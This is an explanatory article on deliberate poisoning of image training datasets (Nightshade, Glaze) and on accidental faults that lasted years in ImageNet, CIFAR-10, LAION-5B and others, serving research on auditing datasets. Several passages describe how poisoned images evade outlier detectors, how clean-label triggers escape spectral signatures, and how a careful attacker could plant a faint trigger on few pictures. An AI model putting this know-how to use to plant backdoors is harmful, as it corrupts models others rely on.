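Some people openly alter pictures to interfere with training. Nightshade, a tool for artists, makes small changes to pictures so that an image generator trained on them may, for example, draw something else when a user asks for a dog, even though the altered pictures still look like dogs to people. A related tool, Glaze, is meant to stop generators from copying an artist's style. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* reports that artists have embraced tools like Nightshade and describes a wider movement that encourages people to post corrupted material, but it gives no figures for how much of that material has ended up in a dataset.

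Some recently scraped collections therefore probably contain deliberately poisoned pictures, but there doesn't seem to be a published count. The original LAION lists predate Nightshade, so their maintainers can't have collected pictures altered with it. Someone who downloads the listed pictures today could still receive altered ones if an artist has replaced a picture at the same address.

Altered pictures are hard to count because the best clues are weak. *Nightshade* (2023) reports that when 1% of the pictures in a dataset were poisoned, an outlier detector caught fewer than 32% of them at a false positive rate of 10%. If a collection of 400 million pictures contained 40,000 altered with Nightshade, the same detector would flag fewer than 12,800 of them, along with 40 million clean ones. Comparing pictures with their captions wouldn't help much either, because a captioning program given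 the altered pictures often still named the subject that the attack was aimed at.

Researchers also lack examples from the web to test on. *GLEAN* (2024), which describes a method for removing Glaze's changes, notes that pictures altered with Glaze aren't labeled. It also estimates that applying Glaze to a large set of paintings would take four to seven months on a single graphics card. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) used only nine original pictures for its main analysis, along with 27 copies that the researchers had altered themselves with Glaze, Nightshade or both.

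A detector that works on prepared pictures may do worse on scraped ones. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) shows this for detectors of watermarks, the visible marks that owners put on pictures to discourage copying. The researchers labelled a random sample of 955 pictures from CommonPool, a large scraped collection, and found watermarks on 106 of them (about 11%). Watermark detectors raised more false alarms on this sample than on a standard test set, because they often mistook ordinary text for a watermark.

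Watermarks show that many owners object to others using their pictures, not that they have poisoned them. But the same approach could give a first estimate of how many pictures have been altered with Nightshade, if a reliable detector existed. If a perfect detector found no altered pictures in a sample of 955, that would show only that they probably make up less than 0.3% of the collection. A collection of 400 million could still contain more than a million of them.

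### Confirmed cases and datasets still to search

As of December 2026, there seems to be no publicly confirmed case of someone deliberately poisoning a public image dataset. Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset when they published, and news coverage of protest tools has described what people are trying to do, not a dataset they have damaged. Few people have searched, so the lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that no attack has happened.

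Carlini and colleagues counted expired domains in ten datasets but searched only Conceptual Captions and LAION-400M for signs of an attack. Huang and colleagues also tested their detector on Conceptual 12M and RedCaps, a collection of captioned pictures from Reddit, but they planted the attacks in those tests themselves and don't report searching either dataset for suspicious images that were already there. Researchers have matched pictures in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with older sources or looked for possible triggers in them, but for purposes other than finding an attack.

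An auditor could extend the domain search without better detectors. PubFig and FaceScrub, two of the older face datasets, come with cryptographic hashes, so the auditor can find changed images without having the originals. COYO-700M comes with perceptual hashes, which would reveal images that had been replaced entirely. The auditor could download the images that are still online, list the domains where some no longer match their hashes, and check which of those domains have changed hands since the dataset's release. PubFig would be the easiest to start with, because it has only about 60,000 images and, of the ten datasets, the largest share of images on expired domains.

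## Faults that stayed in public image datasets for years

Nobody knows how long an attack would go unnoticed, because there is no confirmed one to study, but accidental faults give a rough idea. Several widely used datasets contained watermarks, wrong labels or illegal pictures for years before anyone published a report about them.

| Fault | Dataset released | Fault reported | Images affected |
|---|---|---|---|
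| Copyright tag on PASCAL VOC horses | 2007 | 2016 | About a fifth of the class |
| Chinese watermark on ImageNet cartons | 2012 | 2020 at the latest | About 550 (estimate) |
| Stock-photo watermark on ImageNet apples | 2012 | 2022 | 53 |
| Wrong labels in the CIFAR-10 test set | 2009 | 2021 | At least 54 |
| Wrong labels in ImageNet's validation set | 2012 | 2021 | At least 2,916 |
| Offensive labels in Tiny Images | 2008 | 2020 | Thousands |
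| Child abuse images in LAION-5B | 2022 | 2023 | More than 1,000 confirmed |
| Child abuse images in NudeNet | 2019 | 2025 | More than 120 |

The third column gives the year of a published report. People may well have noticed some of these faults earlier without writing about them.

### The watermark on ImageNet's cartons

Lapuschkin and colleagues reported in 2016 that about a fifth of the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC, an older object-recognition benchmark, had a watermark in the lower left corner. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) reports that a classifier learned to recognise horses by this mark and failed when it was removed. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) reports that the mark was as common in the test images as in the training images, so the test scores did not reveal the problem. Researchers call this a Clever Hans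 effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.

ImageNet's "carton" class has a similar fault. Many of its training pictures have a line of Chinese characters across the middle. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2019) describes the fault in its December 2020 version, eight years after the dataset's release. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) reports that the characters give the names of carton factories or of people to contact there. This is consistent with an accident, since a factory has an obvious reason to put its name on pictures of the cartons it sells.

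*Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022) reports the watermark on 42 of 100 randomly chosen carton pictures from the training set. If the class has 1,300 training images, as most ImageNet classes do, about 550 have the watermark, though the sample is small enough that the true number could be anywhere from about 420 to 670.

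Anyone who opened a dozen of these pictures would almost certainly have seen the characters. The fault lasted because the pictures do show cartons and are labeled correctly, so viewers had no reason to object.

Another clue was in the validation set, the 50,000 images researchers use to test ImageNet models. Li and colleagues found no watermark on any of its carton pictures. ResNet-50 classified only 48% of these correctly, compared with 76% of all validation images. If the 50 validation cartons had come from the same pool as the training cartons, the chance of seeing no watermark would be less than one in 200 million, even at the low end of the estimate. ImageNet's makers had in fact collected the validation images separately. An auditor could look for similar differences between the training and validation images in every class, because a trigger planted only in the training set would also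 create a difference.

### How clustering exposed it

Anders and colleagues looked for the fault in a trained model. They began by calculating which pixels the model had used for each decision. Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts with the model's score for a class and divides it among the units in the layer below, then repeats this down to the pixels. In its simplest form, unit j receives

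R_j = Σ_k (a_j w_jk / Σ_i a_i w_ik) R_k

where a_j is the unit's output, w_jk is the weight of its connection to unit k in the layer above, and R_k is the share of the score that unit k has already received. Units that contributed more get a larger share. The result is a heatmap showing which parts of the picture supported the answer.

ImageNet has more than a million training images, far too many heatmaps for a person to read. Anders and colleagues therefore extended a clustering method from the 2019 Clever Hans paper:

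1. Make a heatmap for every training image in a class.
2. Group the images whose heatmaps are similar.
3. Score the class by how cleanly the groups separate, averaging over several ways of grouping them.
4. Have a person inspect the groups in the classes with the highest scores.

If a model recognises most cartons by their edges and corners but some by a line of text, the cartons recognised by text form their own group. For cartons, the method showed both the Chinese characters and a smaller watermark in the bottom right corner from the trading site Alibaba. This smaller watermark also appears in many other classes. In other classes, the method found a watermark on images of garbage trucks, a grey border around images of mountain bikes, and the heads of mannequins wearing stoles.

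A person using this method still has to decide what counts as a fault. In the "swimming trunks" class, the two most distinct groups were good pictures of trunks, and the suspicious group, which showed men's bare upper bodies, ranked third. A class with a low score can also contain faults. Anders and colleagues checked the 20 lowest-scoring classes by hand and still found occasional cues of this kind. In a test with coloured digits, one model had learned to associate a colour with the digit 8, but the clustering did not reveal this.

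They also tested whether spectral signatures, the detector that looks for a separate group within a class, would find such a fault. To create a backdoor, they added a 3×3 grey patch to 10% of all CIFAR-10 training images and relabelled these as "airplane". The detector ranked the altered images perfectly, with an AUC of 1.0. To imitate the watermark, they added the same patch to 25% of the real airplanes and kept the labels. The AUC was then barely above 0.5, the level of random guessing.

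The network in this test was less than 50% accurate, so the exact figures may not carry over to better models. But the difference makes sense, because only the patch connects a ship labelled "airplane" to its label, whereas a real airplane also has wings. Clean-label poisoning has the same advantage as the watermark, since its images also match their labels.

### How far the watermark's influence spreads

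Li and colleagues added translucent Chinese characters to every validation image to measure the effect on other classes. ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, although its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. Across 19 models, accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 percentage points.

Only part of the lost accuracy comes from models mistaking things for cartons. ResNet-50's average estimate of the probability of "carton" over all the validation images rose from 0.07% to about 7.6%, a much smaller change than the 26.7-point drop in accuracy. Text across the middle of a picture also hides some of what it shows. The choice of text matters a great deal, as these results for ResNet-50 show.

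| Added text | Change in overall accuracy (points) | Change in carton accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese, "shortcut" three times | −26.64 | +40 |
| Chinese, the numbers one to six | −6.12 | +22 |
| Korean, "shortcut" twice | −12.30 | +34 |
| Japanese, "shortcut" | −2.66 | +18 |
| Arabic, "shortcut" | −7.79 | +4 |
| English, "shortcut" | −6.39 | +8 |

Li and colleagues chose the first of these for their main test partly because it had the largest effect. The watermark is a much weaker trigger than a typical planted one, which can work more than 95% of the time.

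CLIP models trained on LAION data also did 12 to 16 points better on cartons with the watermark, and Li and colleagues found similar watermarks on carton pictures in LAION. But the watermark raised these models' average probability of "carton" by only 0.03 points and hardly ever led them to mistake other things for cartons.

The problem affects other classes besides cartons. In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) added random Chinese characters to 998 ImageNet pictures and recorded how the scores for all 1,000 classes changed in 20 models. The scores for "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe" were also sensitive to the characters, and in one model, GoogLeNet, as many as 285 classes were. The researchers had started with 1,000 pictures, one per class, but left out two that already had Chinese watermarks. If those 1,000 were typical, ImageNet's training set would contain roughly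 2,600 such pictures, though an estimate based on two examples could easily be several times too high or too low.

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) examined the "safe" class in another model. Switching off the 20 filters that responded most to the watermark showed that they helped the model recognise safes but were not essential. The model also used some of these filters for legitimate purposes in other classes, so deleting them could make it worse at recognising those classes.

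The sensitivity can also carry over to models built for other tasks. Bykov and colleagues took a model trained on ImageNet, kept everything except its last layer, and trained a new one on Caltech-256, another image dataset. Some of the new classes responded to Chinese characters. Discarding the 0.5% of features most sensitive to the characters greatly reduced this response, and discarding up to 10% had no significant effect on accuracy. However, this remedy requires knowing what the watermark looks like.

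ImageNet seems to have no official release without the watermarked cartons. Makers of newer datasets sometimes screen for watermarks before release. *MONET* (2026), which describes a dataset for training image generators, used two detectors and removed every image that either one flagged. The first flagged 2.70 million images, and the second flagged another 0.66 million that the first had passed, about a fifth of all the images removed.

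### The watermark on Granny Smith apples

Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, found a smaller fault in ImageNet using a program that makes a limited change to a picture to raise a model's confidence in a chosen class as much as possible. They used a model trained to resist tiny misleading changes, because noise that means nothing to a person can fool an ordinary one. When they chose the class "granny smith", shapes resembling text kept appearing in the altered pictures. They then looked through the 1,300 training pictures in that class and found watermarks on 90, 53 of them from the stock-photo site iStockphoto.

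These 53 pictures are about 0.004% of ImageNet's training set. Boreiko and colleagues added the iStockphoto watermark to test images to see whether so few training pictures had any effect. With the watermark, the share of ResNet-50's Granny Smith predictions that were correct fell from 90.3% to 53.2%.

The percentages reflect small numbers of pictures. They fit a test with 30 real Granny Smiths, in which the number of other pictures mistaken for them rose from 3 to 22. If the other classes were the same size, the test had about 30,000 pictures, so the watermark caused roughly one extra picture in 1,600 to be mistaken for a Granny Smith. Most of the drop in accuracy came from pictures mistaken for other classes, such as "safety pin" and "bow", whose shapes resemble the lines in the watermark. The result shows that a model can pick up a cue from a few dozen pictures, but this cue would be of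 little use to an attacker.

### Wrong labels in standard test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller carried out the best-known audit of test labels in 2021, in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They used models to find suspicious labels and people to check them. For each class j, they calculated the model's average confidence on images already labelled j:

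t_j = (1/n_j) Σ p_j(x)

The sum runs over the n_j images with that label, and p_j(x) is the probability that a model not trained on image x assigns to class j. The program flags an image labelled "frog" if its probability of "cat" is above the threshold for cats. Each class has its own threshold because the model is usually more confident about some classes than others.

The program flagged 5,440 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, and crowd workers agreed that 2,916 of these had wrong labels, which is 5.83% of the validation set. They also confirmed label errors in 54 of the 275 images flagged in CIFAR-10's 10,000-image test set, and in 15 of the 100 flagged in MNIST. The true numbers are probably higher, since nobody checked the images that the program didn't flag.

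Experts can find errors that crowd workers miss. For *Bugs in the Data* (2022), Luccioni and Rolnick had ecologists check ImageNet's validation pictures of wild animals. About 12% of the labels were wrong, and in some classes more than 90% were. Another 2022 audit, by Vasudevan and colleagues, reviewed the answers from a leading model that were still scored as wrong on ImageNet and concluded that nearly half were correct.

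Existing label errors could hide deliberate relabelling. An attacker who changed 50 test labels in CIFAR-10 to favour one model would raise the number of known errors from 54 to at most 104, about 1% of the test set. In ImageNet's training set, an error rate of 5.83% would mean about 75,000 wrong labels. If an attacker had relabelled 128 images, those would make up only about one in 580 of the wrong labels.

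An auditor could look for a pattern among the errors, such as labels that match the favoured model's answers, but accidental errors also form patterns, as the animal classes show. Annotators who can't tell two species of snake apart will make the same mistake repeatedly.

The original label files for these datasets are still widely used. Researchers have published corrected labels separately, partly because changing the official labels would make new scores hard to compare with old ones.

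### Datasets withdrawn over their contents

The labels in Tiny Images visibly included racist and sexist slurs, because its makers had used those nouns as search terms. Prabhu and Birhane drew attention to them in 2020 by counting the pictures under each slur, which required no special detector. MIT withdrew the collection instead of cleaning it, saying that it was too large and its pictures too small for people to inspect them all.

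Illegal images in LAION-5B were far rarer. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe warned in 2021 that LAION-400M contained pornography and other abusive material. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory later searched LAION-5B specifically for child sexual abuse material. He published his report, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, in December 2023, 21 months after the dataset's release.

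Thiel started with entries that LAION's own classifier had rated as almost certainly unsafe. He had the images compared with PhotoDNA's perceptual hashes of known abuse images, then searched for entries with similar CLIP representations. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection helped verify the results. He identified 3,226 suspected entries, fewer than one in a million, and outside organisations confirmed more than 1,000 of them. Many links were already dead, so the original number was probably higher.

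The cleaned version that LAION released in August 2024 doesn't affect copies that people had already downloaded or models they had already trained.

In October 2025, the Canadian Centre reported a similar discovery in NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 pictures for training nudity detectors. The collection contained more than 120 images of known or identified victims. Academic Torrents had offered the dataset since 2019 and removed it after the centre's warning.

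Both searches depended on records of known images, and no such records exist for poisoned pictures.

### How long a planted fault could last

All but one of the faults in the table lasted at least six years before someone reported them. The table probably understates how long faults last, because it can include only those that people found. An undiscovered fault that has been in ImageNet since 2012, for example, would already have lasted 14 years.

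A careful attacker would also avoid the features that exposed the known faults. The carton watermark was large and appeared in the same place on about two fifths of the pictures in its class. An attacker could put a faint trigger on far fewer pictures and check that it didn't stand out.

A planted backdoor may, however, be easier to discover than an accidental fault. An attacker usually wants the backdoor to work reliably, and a strong effect can be easier to detect, as the grey-patch test showed for false labels. The attacker also has to use the trigger at some point, which produces failures that a victim may investigate. Nobody gained anything by putting Chinese characters on pictures of brooms, so nobody had a reason to cause such failures with them.

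These faults may have gone unnoticed for so long mostly because nobody was looking for them. Researchers who wanted to understand models developed the methods that exposed the watermarks, and some of those methods didn't exist when the datasets came out. The label audits, the slur counts and the search for abuse images each found a lot once someone had decided what to look for, so they provide little evidence about how well a general search would do.

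Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, came closest to one. For each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, they found the directions in which a model's representations varied most and selected ten that could make the model confident of the class by themselves. For each direction, a program drew a picture that activated it strongly, starting from plain grey, and listed the five training images that activated it most. A researcher marked the direction as suspicious if these pictures consistently showed something other than the object in the label. The marking took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in all. After a second person checked the results, 322 suspicious features remained in 233 classes.

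One of these features was the bird feeder. About 15% of the hummingbird pictures show a whole feeder, and several models classify a feeder with no bird as a hummingbird. Two people found hundreds of unintended cues in a dataset others had used for ten years, in less time than it takes to view 5,000 pictures at ten seconds each.

The search favoured features that were common within a class and easy for a person to recognise, so it could easily miss a faint ripple or a mark on only a few pictures. If it did find a planted object, that object would be one of more than 300 entries on the list, and someone would still have to trace where its pictures came from.
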